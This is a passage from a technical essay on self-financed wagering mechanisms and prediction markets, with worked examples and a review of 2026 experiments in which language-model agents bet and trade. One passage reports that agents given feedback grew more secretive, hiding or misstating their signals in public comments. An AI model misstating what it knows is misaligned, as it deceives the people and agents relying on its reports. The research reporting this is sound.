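Freeman and colleagues prove that the conflict remains no matter how many people bet, even if they all stake the same amount. It may matter little in a big pool, though, because hardly anyone in a group of fifty had a reason to lie under the consensus mechanism.

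Any three of the four properties can coexist. The consensus mechanism lacks only truthfulness. A rule that confiscates every stake lacks only willing participation. It gives nobody a reason to lie, because no report affects anyone's payment, and it leaves nobody with money for a side bet. An operator who sells unlimited tickets at fixed prices lacks only protection against losses. Most of the redesigned rules have these three properties but leave some agreeable bets unmade.

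### Paying people for beating the average score

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed the *weighted-score mechanism*. Each person reports a probability and stakes some money. After the outcome, a proper scoring rule gives each report a score between 0 and 1, and

profit = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

Suppose the score is 1 minus the squared error, and Ann and Ben stake 1 unit each. If the event happens, Ann scores 0.96 and Ben 0.64. The average is 0.80, so Ann gains 0.16 and Ben loses 0.16. If it doesn't happen, Ann scores 0.36 and Ben 0.84, so Ann loses 0.24 and Ben gains 0.24.

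The rule is budget balanced because deviations from a weighted average always sum to zero when they are given the same weights. It is sybil-proof because splitting a stake between several accounts changes neither the average nor the profit per unit staked.

The mechanism is truthful because Ann's report can change her own score but not Ben's. Her score is part of the average, so with half the stakes she keeps only half of any improvement, but her report can't change that fraction. She therefore does best by maximising her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly.

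The payments work as if Ann bought tickets that each pay 1 if the event happens, at a price that starts at Ben's 0.4 and rises to whatever she reports. If she thinks a ticket is worth 0.8 and reports that, she buys 0.4 of a ticket at an average price of 0.6, for a total of 0.24. Reporting 0.9 would buy her another 0.1 of a ticket at prices between 0.8 and 0.9, which is more than she thinks it is worth. If she reported 0.7, she would miss the chance to buy 0.1 of a ticket for less than she thinks it is worth.

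An earlier rule by Kilgour and Gerchak compared each person's score with the average of everyone else's and required everyone to risk the same amount. That rule isn't sybil-proof. If Ann faced two people with Ben's opinion and the event happened, she would gain 0.32 under one name and 0.43 under two.

### From an ordinary pool to weighted scores

*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) derives the quadratic version from an ordinary pool in two steps. The first step multiplies every profit and loss by P, the pool price of the true outcome. Per unit staked, someone who backed the winner then gains 1 − P instead of 1/P − 1, and someone who backed a loser loses P instead of the whole unit.

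This removes the reason to bet on the less likely side. Suppose again that Ann believes 0.8 and the price is 0.9. With the reduced payments, a one-unit bet on the event earns 0.1 if she is right and loses 0.1 if she is wrong, for an expected profit of 0.06. A one-unit bet against it has an expected loss of 0.54. She does best to back the side she thinks more likely, and she doesn't need to know the price.

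But she would make the same bet whether she thought the probability was 0.6 or 0.9. In the second step, bettors therefore report probabilities and are judged by a proper score instead of just as right or wrong.

Lambert and colleagues prove that the quadratic version is essentially the only smooth rule that meets all of these conditions:

- It ignores who people are and what currency they use.
- It gives no advantage to people who split their stakes.
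- It pays people more, on average, the closer their reports are to the true probability.
- It pays people less when their rivals' reports get closer to the truth.

(The one freedom left is to shrink all the payments by the same factor.)

The operator also learns more from the reports than from a pool price. If Ann and Cara both report 0.8, an operator who knows that their signals are independent can combine the reports into the correct probability, 0.94. The price in a proportional pool would not equal 0.94.

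The proof of truthfulness assumes that people learn nothing from the amount others stake. Lambert and colleagues show that if they do, the best report differs slightly from the honest one. In their example, one uninformed person bets 1 unit for fun on an event with even odds. An expert who always knows the outcome bets 10. A second expert bets 10 only after learning that the event won't happen.

When the second expert takes part, the uninformed bettor holds a smaller share of the stakes, and their score has a slightly larger effect on their profit. So they should give those cases more weight and report 0.494 instead of 0.5. This kind of bias shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows, so it would rarely matter outside very small groups.

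### The price of truthfulness

Weighted scores move much less money between Ann and Ben than an ordinary pool does:

| | Ben pays Ann if the event happens | Ann pays Ben if it does not | Combined expected profit, each by their own belief | Ann's expected profit if the real chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, best-return betting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Pool, proportional betting | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
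| Weighted scores | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The weighted-score bet has the same price as the proportional one, 0.6, but is about half the size. After making it, Ann still has 0.76 that she can't lose, and Ben has 0.84. Both would like to bet more of it, which the theorem's last condition rules out.

Small payments weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose Ann and Ben both think an event has even odds, and Ann can pay to learn the outcome. She would earn 0.33 from knowing it in a proportional pool but only 0.125 with weighted scores, so under weighted scores she would turn down research that costs 0.2. However, weighted scores would pay her something for every refinement of her forecast, unlike a best-return bettor.

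The small payments also open a loophole. Someone who reports 0.8 can't lose more than 64 per cent of their stake, because their score is never below 0.36 and nobody can score more than 1. If Ann has enough cash for the deposit, she can declare a stake of 1.56 and still risk only 1 unit. This raises her expected profit from 0.080 to 0.098. If she also reports 0.7, she can declare 2.04 at the same risk, and her expected profit rises to 0.101. So the rule rewards truthful probability reports only if people don't choose their stakes strategically.

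Lambert and colleagues describe two ways an operator with money to spend can make the payments larger. One is to add a lump sum to the pot and divide the total in the same proportions. If the operator adds 2 units to Ann and Ben's 2, their results become twice as sensitive to the outcome. But Ben then makes a profit of 0.68 even if the event happens, so the subsidy also attracts people who know nothing about the event.

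Alternatively, the operator can join as a bettor with its own forecast. Suppose it stakes 2 units on a forecast of 0.5 and the event's real chance is 0.7. It expects to pay Ann 0.015 and to collect 0.025 from Ben, whose forecast is worse than its own. This gives people who know less than the operator a reason to stay away, but the amounts are tiny unless the stakes are large.

### Removing the risk-free profit

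Weighted scores also pay people who have no information, if they can guess what the others will report. Suppose a third person stakes 1 unit alongside Ann and Ben and reports 0.6, the average of their two reports. This person gains 0.027 whether or not the event happens. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, gives the full range of reports that can't lose. In this example, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.63.

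The profit exists because forecasts are scored by squared error. When Ann and Ben disagree, the average of their scores is always lower than the score of their average forecast, so anyone who reports that forecast beats their average score. People who report simultaneously can't know the average, but someone's forecast may fall in the safe range by accident, and they then profit because it lies between two forecasts that disagree.

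Chen and colleagues remove the profit by changing the benchmark. Their *no-arbitrage wagering mechanism* compares each person's score with the score that the average of the other reports would have received, instead of with the average of the other scores. The operator keeps the difference. With all three bettors, the payments are:

| | Weighted scores, event happens | No-arbitrage, event happens | Weighted scores, event does not happen | No-arbitrage, event does not happen |
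|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.8) | +0.147 | +0.140 | −0.253 | −0.260 |
| Ben (0.4) | −0.173 | −0.180 | +0.227 | +0.220 |
| Third bettor (0.6) | +0.027 | 0 | +0.027 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | +0.040 | 0 | +0.040 |

The rule stays truthful because the new benchmark doesn't depend on a person's own report. But it is no longer exactly budget balanced. The operator takes 0.04 whatever happens, which leaves the bettors with even less to gain.

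The new rule also lets a bettor benefit when a rival's report moves closer to what the bettor believes, which Lambert and colleagues wanted to prevent. Suppose the third bettor's true belief is 0.6 and Ben raises his report from 0.4 to match it. The third bettor's benchmark rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and their expected profit rises from zero to 0.007.

### Selling tickets in two auctions

The *double clinching auction* is the most successful attempt to move more money without losing truthfulness. Freeman and colleagues designed it to get as close as possible to the limit in their theorem. As in the consensus mechanism, the operator sells equal numbers of "yes" and "no" tickets. The operator owes 1 on each pair, so it can't lose money if each pair sells for at least 1.

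A separate auction sells each kind of ticket. The price starts at zero and rises. Bettors drop out of the "yes" auction when the price reaches their reported probability. A bettor gets tickets whenever the other bettors can no longer afford all the remaining tickets.

Suppose the operator has 2.5 "yes" tickets to sell. Two bettors have 1 unit each and report 0.5 and 0.7, and everyone else reports less than 0.4. Until the price reaches 0.4, either bettor could buy all 2.5 tickets, so the auction sells none. At a price of 0.41, each can afford only 2.44 tickets, so the auction sells each bettor the 0.06 that the other can't afford. It sells more tickets in the same way as the price rises.

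When the number of tickets is fixed, a bettor does best by reporting honestly, because the other bettors' demand determines when the bettor gets tickets and at what price. The bettor's own report determines only when they drop out. Staying in too long means paying more for tickets than the bettor thinks they are worth, and leaving too early means missing tickets priced below that value.

A bettor might lie to change the number of tickets on sale. The operator therefore chooses the number at which the first "yes" ticket and the first "no" ticket sell for a combined price of exactly 1. Prices only rise from there, so each pair brings in at least 1. Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying to change this number. Any lie that increases it leaves the liar with either no tickets or tickets that cost at least as much as the liar thinks they are worth.

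To compare the rules, they ran each one on the ProbabilitySports football forecasts, again with generated stakes that were either equal or very unequal:

| | Share of stakes at risk, equal stakes | Share of stakes at risk, unequal stakes | Bettors risking their whole stake, unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus mechanism (not truthful) | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Double clinching auction | 97% | 80% | 83% |
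| No-arbitrage mechanism | 21% | 20% | 0% |
| Weighted scores | 17% | 16% | 0% |

With equal stakes, the auction puts almost as much money at risk as the consensus mechanism does. It does less well in small groups, but even with five bettors and unequal stakes it moves about twice as much money as the weighted-score rule. A bettor who declares too large a stake could lose all of it.

The auction also has drawbacks. The operator's surplus was about 4 per cent of the stakes when they were unequal, though only about 0.2 per cent when they were equal. The auction needs at least four bettors, so Ann and Ben couldn't use it by themselves, and it works only for questions with two outcomes. It also encourages honesty less strongly than a strictly proper score does, because a false or careless report never helps the bettor but sometimes does no harm.

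The simulations treat every forecast as an honest, fixed belief, so they show how much people would bet under each rule, but not whether people would understand two simultaneous clinching auctions well enough to trust them. I expect the auctions' complexity to be a bigger obstacle for casual bettors than for software.

### Adding a lottery

The theorem applies to rules in which the reports, stakes and outcome fully determine the payments. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) avoids it by making the payments partly random.

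Their simplest design first calculates what each person would receive under a truthful rule such as weighted scores. It then hands out lottery tickets in those proportions and draws one to win the whole pot. If the event happens, Ann would have received 1.16 of the 2 units under the truthful rule, so she gets a 58 per cent chance of winning both, and Ben gets a 42 per cent chance. If the event doesn't happen, Ann's chance is 38 per cent and Ben's is 62 per cent.

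Their average payments are the same as before, so people who care only about expected profit still report honestly. Everyone now risks their whole stake, so nobody has spare money for a side bet, and the rule satisfies all four conditions.

I think this solves the formal problem better than the practical one. Ann's expected profit is still only 0.08, so she has no more reason to do research than without the lottery. Luck also plays a larger part, because Ben still takes everything 42 per cent of the time when the event he thought unlikely happens. A bettor who wants their wealth to grow over many rounds would never put all of it into such a lottery, because one bad draw would end their betting.

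A second design, the *surrogate* mechanism, randomises the outcome instead. For each bettor, it flips the true outcome with a known probability, scores the report against this noisy outcome, and corrects for the noise. Suppose the probability of a flip is 0.25. Ann's report of 0.8 gets a corrected score of 1.26 if the noisy outcome is that the event happened, and 0.06 if it is that the event didn't happen. If the event did happen, her average score is 0.75 × 1.26 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.96, the same as her ordinary score.

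The corrected scores are further apart than the originals, so more money is at risk. Unlike the lottery, this version also works when the operator has only an unreliable report of what happened. If the operator knows how often such reports are wrong, the same correction keeps the payments right on average.

### Charging more as demand rises

All these rules treat early and late reports alike, so someone who expects to learn more by Friday has no reason to report on Monday. Axelrod and colleagues gave their students a reason to buy early by raising ticket prices every second. In the *dynamic parimutuel market*, which Pennock proposed in 2004, prices change with demand rather than time.

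People buy shares in outcomes, and those who hold shares in the true outcome split the whole pool equally per share. The design needs a formula for the price of the next share. One natural choice is to make the ratio of the two prices equal to the ratio of shares sold. Let x be the number of shares sold on the event and y the number sold against it. If M is the money in the pool, the price of the next share is the rate at which M grows as someone buys it. The ratio condition then makes M depend only on x² + y². If doubling all the shares is also to double the money, then, up to a choice of units,

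M = √(x² + y²)

price of the next share on the event = x ÷ √(x² + y²)

payout per share if the event happens = √(x² + y²) ÷ x

The price is never above 1 and the payout is never below 1, so nobody who buys and holds shares in the true outcome can lose. The prices add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities, but their squares add up to 1. A buyer breaks even on a small purchase when the probability times the payout equals the price, which happens when the probability is x² ÷ (x² + y²).

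Suppose the operator opens the market by buying 30 shares on the event and 40 against it, for 50 units. The implied probability is 0.36. Ann spends 8 units on the event and gets 12 shares, which raises the probability to 0.52. Ben then copies her with another 8 units, but gets only 10.5 shares. If the event happens, each share pays 1.26:

| | Spent | Shares | Received if the event happens | Profit |
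|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, first | 8 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| Ben, second | 8 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 5.2 |

They would have received the same amount in an ordinary pool. Ben's purchase still hurts Ann, who would have made 8.6 without it, but she keeps most of her reward for going first. If the operator also buys shares back at the current price, Ann can sell her shares for 9.1 immediately after Ben's purchase and make a profit before anyone knows the outcome.

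The operator must put in some money at the start, because the formula gives no price when nobody holds shares. Its loss is limited because each of its winning shares returns at least 1. In this example, it can lose at most 20 units if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't. Buyers, like people in an ordinary pool, don't know how much a winning share will pay until trading stops.

Yahoo and the publisher O'Reilly Media tried the design in public in 2005, in the Tech Buzz Game. Players used play money to buy shares in competing technologies, and the number of Yahoo searches for each technology determined the payouts. The pricing rule let ordinary internet users trade at any time without waiting for someone to take the other side. But people with only play money at stake have little reason to do research, so the game tested the pricing rule more than the incentive to gather information.

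### Paying for each improvement

The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* goes further and protects an early reporter from being copied at all. The sponsor posts a starting forecast, and anyone can change it at any time. In the logarithmic version, someone who changes an outcome's probability from p to r receives the following if that outcome occurs:

b × ln(r/p)

A negative amount means that they pay the sponsor. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of all the payments.

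Let b be 100 and the starting forecast 0.5. Ann believes the probability is 0.8 and changes the forecast to match. She receives 47 if the event happens and pays 92 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain 19.3. This is b times the 0.193 nats by which her belief differs from the starting forecast, so her expected gain is proportional to the information she adds. If Ben sees her report and agrees with it, he leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing. If he later learns that the event is certain to happen and raises the forecast to 1, he receives 22. Ann's payment is the same in both cases.

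The payments add up in a simple way. Each person in effect pays off the previous reporter's score and collects their own, so the intermediate scores cancel. The sponsor's total payment is

b × ln(final probability of the true outcome ÷ starting probability)

The final probability can't exceed 1, so if the forecast starts with n equally likely outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln n, however many people take part. With two outcomes and b = 100, the limit is 69.3. The limit is higher if the sponsor starts with a confident forecast. A sponsor that starts at 0.9 and 0.1 can lose up to 230 if the less likely outcome occurs.

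*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (Agrawal, Delage and colleagues, 2009) traces how later work turned Hanson's rule into a market maker with a cost formula. The sponsor sells shares that always pay 1 if the outcome occurs. With x shares sold on the event and y against it, the total that buyers have paid changes by the same amount as b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)). This formula replaces the √(x² + y²) used in the dynamic pool. Buyers know exactly what a winning share will pay, and the sponsor takes on the risk they would otherwise bear.

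The subsidy makes research profitable even when nobody foolish is betting. A sensor reading that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 0.368 nats of information when the current forecast is 0.5. If Ann can buy that reading and report first, it is worth up to 36.8 to her with b at 100. A sponsor can therefore choose b to match the cost of the research it wants. But Freeman and Pennock observe that sponsors will subsidise only forecasts that affect valuable decisions, and that almost all real betting operators charge their customers instead.

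Paying people for each improvement to the forecast encourages them to report early in some cases but not all. Suppose Ann and Cara each have an independent signal about the same event that is right 80 per cent of the time. The first to report expects to earn 0.19 × b and the second 0.13 × b, because the forecast already includes part of what the second person knows. Both should therefore report as soon as they can.

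Suppose that a merger will go ahead only if the shareholders and the regulator both approve, and that each is equally likely to approve or refuse, independently of the other. Ann knows what the shareholders will do and Cara knows what the regulator will do. The forecast starts at 0.25. Whoever reports first raises it to 0.5 or lowers it to 0, for an expected payment of 0.22 × b. The second report settles any remaining doubt, for an expected payment of 0.35 × b. Ann and Cara would each prefer the other to go first, so the sponsor's forecast could stay at 0.25 until just before the deadline, even though together they know the answer.

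## A pool of language-model agents

Language models can state probabilities and place bets, so an experimenter can fill a pool with them and control exactly what information each one receives. Qian did this in July 2026 with copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. Before collecting the data, Qian pre-registered the experiment by publishing the predictions and the range of results that would confirm them.

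In the first part, the agents only stated probabilities, and Qian calculated what they would have earned by betting according to those probabilities. In the second part, the agents placed bets for 40 rounds.

### What the agents knew

The world in the experiment consisted of three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there were eight possible states. Learning all three bits is worth 3 × ln 2 = 2.079 nats. Qian divided the information among the agents in five ways, the last of which used a world with only one hidden bit:

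| Arrangement | What the agents saw | Information per agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bits | Each of three agents saw a different bit | 0.693 |
| Overlapping pairs | Each of three agents saw a different pair of bits | 1.386 |
| Clones | Two agents saw the first bit and one saw the second | 0.693 |
| Noisy sensors | Each of three agents saw a different bit through a sensor that was wrong 10 per cent of the time | 0.368 |
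| Split secret | One agent saw a coin toss, and the other saw whether the coin differed from the hidden bit | 0 |

For each signal an agent might receive, Qian asked the model twelve times for the probability of every state and averaged the answers. A program then gave the agents equal wealth and split each agent's bets in proportion to these averages. It calculated growth rates over every possible combination of bits and signals, so the results did not depend on a random draw of them.

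### A test of growth gaps with hardly any gaps

When two agents update their beliefs correctly and bet in proportion to them, the difference between their wealth's growth rates equals the difference in their information. Qian set a tolerance of 0.05 nats for testing this prediction on the language-model agents. The largest error was 0.046 nats, so the prediction passed.

This equation always holds for correct updaters, so it can fail only if the reported probabilities are wrong. Suppose an agent whose sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time reports 0.99 instead of 0.9. Its information, calculated from its reports, would be 0.637 nats, 0.269 more than for an honest agent with the same sensor. But its wealth would grow 0.144 nats a round more slowly than the honest agent's, because it would lose almost everything whenever the sensor was wrong. Both sides of the equation are calculated from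 the same reports, so the test mainly measures whether the agents are calibrated and doesn't provide separate evidence that knowledge leads to earnings.

This was an easy test of calibration because the prompts stated how often each sensor was wrong. An agent whose sensor had a 10 per cent error rate had to do little more than turn that figure into a probability of 0.9.

The comparison between agents was also a weak test. In each of the four arrangements Qian used for it, all the agents had the same amount of information, so the true gaps were zero. The test would have passed even if all three agents with noisy sensors had reported 0.99, because both sides of the equation would still have been zero.

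Only the overlapping pairs produced a noticeable gap. One agent answered too cautiously on one of its signals, so it claimed 1.301 nats instead of 1.386. The predicted gap in growth was therefore 0.085 nats. The 0.046 miss came from this arrangement and is more than half the predicted gap.

The amounts of information the agents claimed are better evidence. In the other three arrangements, these amounts matched the correct ones to four decimal places, so the model could clearly turn a well-described signal into the right probabilities.

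Language-model agents can overestimate their own accuracy. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), agents based on four Claude models built forecasting programs from disguised market data. Their forecasts typically had a correlation of about 0.11 with the results. But in 39 of the 162 runs where the agent reported an estimate of this correlation, the estimate was too high by more than 0.2.

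Most of these agents had tested their programs on randomly chosen days, whose results overlapped with those of neighbouring days in the training data. An agent that made this mistake in a pool would bet much too confidently. None of the large overstatements came from Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the four models.

In another part of the study, agents staked virtual money on their own forecasting programs. The platform paid each agent its stake multiplied by a score, so no wealth passed between agents and none profited from another's overconfidence.

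### What the agents knew together

Qian also measured what each group of agents would know if it shared everything, by showing one copy of the model all of the group's signals. The results were uneven:

| Signals shown to one copy | Value of a perfect forecast (nats) | Value of the model's forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate bits | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| Both clones' signals | 0.693 | 0.693 |
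| Two overlapping pairs | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| All three overlapping pairs | 2.079 | 1.769 |
| All three noisy readings | 1.104 | 0.638 |

Any two overlapping pairs reveal all three bits, so the third pair added no new information. Including it still made the model's forecast worse. With three noisy readings, the model lost more than 40 per cent of the available information.

Qian had made two predictions about these groups, and both held in testing. One was that an extra signal would add no more to a large group than to a small one, as theory requires when the signals are independent given the true state. But a poor forecast from the full group makes this test easier to pass, because it lowers the apparent value of the last signal.

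The other prediction was that no group's growth rate would exceed the entropy of the world, 2.079 nats. It couldn't have failed, because at the starting odds a bet on one of eight equally likely states multiplies the money by at most 8, and ln 8 is 2.079.

### Two signals that are worthless alone

The split secret was a more demanding test. Someone who knows both the coin and whether it differs from the hidden bit can work out the bit. For example, if the coin is 1 and the two differ, the bit must be 0. Someone who knows only one of these facts still has to give the bit a probability of 0.5. An encrypted message and its key can be related in the same way.

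Each agent separately reported 0.5, which is worth nothing. The copy that saw both signals had to work out the logic from a description in words, and its forecast was worth 0.621 nats. That is 90 per cent of the maximum and well above the pass mark of 0.347 that Qian had set. No formula could have matched that result from the two separate reports, because both are 0.5 whatever the bit is.

A pool has the same problem. If these two agents are the only bettors, each splits its money evenly, so the price is 0.5 and both get their stakes back. They also earn nothing in a larger pool at that price. Neither can learn the other's signal from the odds, because their bets carry no information about it.

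In the merger example, Ann knew the shareholders' decision and Cara knew the regulator's, so either could improve the forecast alone. A split secret is more extreme because neither person can. Even a market scoring rule then pays nothing to the first person who reports, and the second learns nothing from that report.

Each signal is valuable only to an agent that has the other. An agent with neither would pay nothing for the coin toss, but one that knows whether the coin and the bit differ could use the coin toss to earn 0.693 nats a round in a large pool priced at 0.5. The agent that saw the coin gains nothing by giving the result away, and if it also bets in the pool, it may help a rival take its money. The two agents need an agreement to share their winnings, because the pool's payout rule doesn't provide for this.

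### Forty rounds of live betting

In the second part of the experiment, each agent saw its signal, its wealth and the previous round's odds, then divided its bet among the eight states. Qian ran each pool five times with different random seeds.

In one pool, three agents saw the same bit with error rates of 0, 10 and 25 per cent. The agent that always saw it correctly ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five runs. The other two also finished in order of accuracy in four runs, and tied at zero in the fifth.

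This was Qian's second attempt. In the first, only 36 per cent of the bets were usable, because the agents often reached the length limit on their answers before stating a bet. The software replaced the missing bets with even bets, and these replacements largely determined who got rich. Qian published the corrections before running the market again, and this time every answer was usable.

The agent with perfect readings would have won under very different betting styles. With proportional betting, its advantage of 0.325 nats a round over the second-best agent adds up to 13 nats after 40 rounds, which typically makes it more than 400,000 times as rich. If the second-best agent instead staked everything on its reading every round, it would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of having any wealth left after 40 rounds. The final shares are therefore weak evidence that the agents bet in proportion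 to their beliefs. The tie at zero suggests that at least some of them didn't, because a proportional bettor with a noisy sensor never loses everything.

### How identical agents became unequal

The other live pool used the clone arrangement, with two agents who saw the same bit and a third who saw a different one. Qian predicted that the clones would finish with nearly equal wealth in at least four of the five runs. They did so in only two:

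| Run | First clone's share | Second clone's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | No result | No result |

The fifth run failed because no agent had bet on the true state in one round, so the payout formula divided by zero. This shouldn't happen if agents bet in proportion to their beliefs. Each agent's signal was always correct and left four states equally likely, so a proportional bettor would have put a quarter of its money on each, including the true one. The agents must have bet on fewer states. In the first part of the experiment, the same model had reported the correct probabilities for these signals, so its bets didn't match its stated beliefs.

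Qian attributes the clones' inequality to all-in bets combined with randomness in the model's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose two clones each have 1 unit and know that four states are equally likely. One stakes everything on the first state and the other on the second. If the first state occurs, one clone has 2 units and the other has none. The loser can never bet again, however good its later forecasts would have been. If both had spread their money evenly over the four states, no wealth would have moved between them.

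This explains how a stray bet could ruin an agent for good, but it doesn't quite fit the reported results, because the poorer clone still had money at the end of both unequal runs. The inequality doesn't require ruin, since nothing in the pool evens out the wealth of identical agents. The ratio of their wealth changes only when they put different fractions of their money on the true state. If two equally wealthy clones bet identically except for one round, in which one puts three times as large a fraction on the true state, their wealth stays at 3 to 1 afterward.

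Small differences also accumulate. If random variation typically changes the ratio of two clones' wealth by about 10 per cent a round, one will typically have nearly twice as much as the other after 40 rounds. Wealth then depends partly on luck, and the richer clone has more influence on the price even though both have the same information.

According to *KellyBench* (2026), a betting benchmark, nearly every model tested discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, but many then staked flat amounts or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a fraction of the Kelly amount but never managed to use it. It ended by accidentally staking 98 per cent of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

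*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that even a forecaster that follows the Kelly formula can make bets that are much too large if it has misjudged its advantage over the market. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will bet sensibly just because it can explain how to.

### When one agent owns the pool

Once one agent holds 99.9 per cent of the wealth, the price is almost exactly that agent's belief. This did no harm in Qian's first live pool, where the other agents had only worse readings of the same bit, but it would if they had information that the dominant agent lacked.

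Suppose one agent reads the first bit perfectly, and another reads the second bit with a 10 per cent error rate. If they start with equal wealth and the second agent's sensor shows a 1, the pool's probability that the second bit is 1 is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.7. The first agent gets 0.325 nats more information per round, so with proportional betting it typically owns nearly all the wealth after 40 rounds. The pool's probability that the second bit is 1 is then about 0.5, because the second agent has too little money to affect the price, even though its readings are as accurate as before.

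The price would also respond slowly if the poorer agent became the better one. Starting with 0.1 per cent of the wealth and a new advantage of 0.325 nats a round, it would typically need about 21 rounds to match the other agent's wealth.

Qian's experiment leaves out several things that would affect a real pool. The agents were not paid for accurate reports. In the first part, their answers were not competing bids, so the agents had no reason to shade them. The live pool had no takeout, and agents couldn't enter or leave.

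Some agents might prefer not to bet. The 2026 study *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* describes a market for agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, agents instructed to tolerate little risk rarely traded, so the main experiment excluded them.

### Working out what other agents know

Qian's agents could learn nothing about the new bits from the previous round's odds, so the experiment couldn't show whether agents learn from each other's bets on the same question. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in a prediction market that used the logarithmic market scoring rule. Unlike bettors in a pool, the agents took turns moving a public price, and each could see the earlier trades.

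Each market had three agents and three random signals, which the prompts described as whether a company's sales in three countries had passed a target. The agents traded on whether the company would meet its profit target. Together, they always had enough information to know the answer. The four versions of the question differed in how much the agents had to infer from each other:

| Difficulty | What each agent saw | The answer was Yes if | Actual signals | Correct answer |
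|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two were Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes |
| Medium | One signal | All three were Yes | Yes, Yes, No | No |
| Hard | One signal | All three were Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes |
| Very hard | Two signals | Exactly two were Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | No |

In the easy version, the first agent sees a Yes. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two signals is also Yes, so the agent should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer the first signal from that price, because a No would have led to 0.25. It also sees a Yes, so the answer must be Yes and it should move the price to 1.

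The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that doesn't move. Each agent sees every signal except one:

1. The first agent sees two Yeses. The answer depends on the signal it can't see, so it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two Noes, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that the second and third signals aren't both No.
2. The second agent also sees two Yeses and leaves the price at 0.5.
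3. The third agent sees that the first two signals are Yes. If the third had been No, the second agent would have worked out that exactly two were Yes and moved the price to 1. It didn't, so the third signal must be Yes and the answer must be No.

Theory predicts that rational traders would reach the right price in all four versions. In January 2026, Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight models, from small ones that run on a local computer to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April, another 576 markets used three of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how often the final price was within 0.1 of the truth:

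| Difficulty | Median price of the correct answer, January | Four most capable teams, January | Stronger models, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

The medium version is a weak test because the third agent sees a No, which gives it the answer without any information from the others. The hard version is a better test, and even the stronger models reached the right price on it only about half the time.

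In the very hard version, the stronger models' main advantage was that they made fewer confident mistakes. The price ended close to the wrong answer in 30 per cent of the markets across all the January teams, but in only 10 per cent of the April markets. The share of prices near 0.5 rose from 38 to 66 per cent. A price near 0.5 is safer to act on than a confident wrong one, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Galanis compares the failures with human experiments, in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Companies have released stronger models since April, so newer agents may do better.

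Each difficulty level used only one set of signals, which makes some of the apparent successes hard to interpret. The less capable agents tended to push the price of Yes to about 0.75 in both the hard and very hard versions, although the correct answer was Yes in one and No in the other. They may have favoured Yes regardless of the signals. Varying the true signals within each version would have distinguished such a bias from real inference.

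### Feedback, comments and the order of trading

In about half of the January markets, the agents' prompts summarised what had and hadn't affected accuracy and profits in the earlier markets. Galanis found no improvement in accuracy from this feedback, even among the more capable models. The markets with feedback ran after the others instead of alongside them, but used the same versions of the models.

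This feedback consisted of general findings rather than a record of each agent's own successes and failures, so it doesn't show whether agents could learn from their winnings over many rounds of betting.

The feedback did make agents more secretive. In markets that allowed public comments, agents wrote an average of 84 words in private notes but only 40 in public. After receiving feedback, they widened this gap by 15 words and were more likely to hide or misstate their signals. Allowing comments had no clear effect on accuracy.

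The agents timed their secrecy poorly. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. In round 6 of those markets, the agent trading still had another trade to make, so it had a reason to hide its signal. The first two agents didn't become more open on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

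Going last seemed to be an advantage. From a starting balance of £1,000, the first agent lost an average of £58 and the second lost £100, while the third gained £20. The third agent's advantage over the second was only marginally significant under the more cautious statistical test. The agents lost money overall because they often moved the price further from the truth, which the market scoring rule penalizes.

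An agent's profit also depended on its rivals' ability, even with an operator's money in the market. Each extra point on an index of model capability was associated with £14 more profit for the agent, and each extra point in the team's average with £11 less.

### Many copies of the same model

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes on questions they must answer from general knowledge. This weakness couldn't show up with Qian's bits, because the agents received correct descriptions of their signals.

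Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested ten agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The agents traded on questions about common misconceptions and carried their wealth over from one question to the next. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70. If r is that correlation and N is the number of agents, they are worth

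N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

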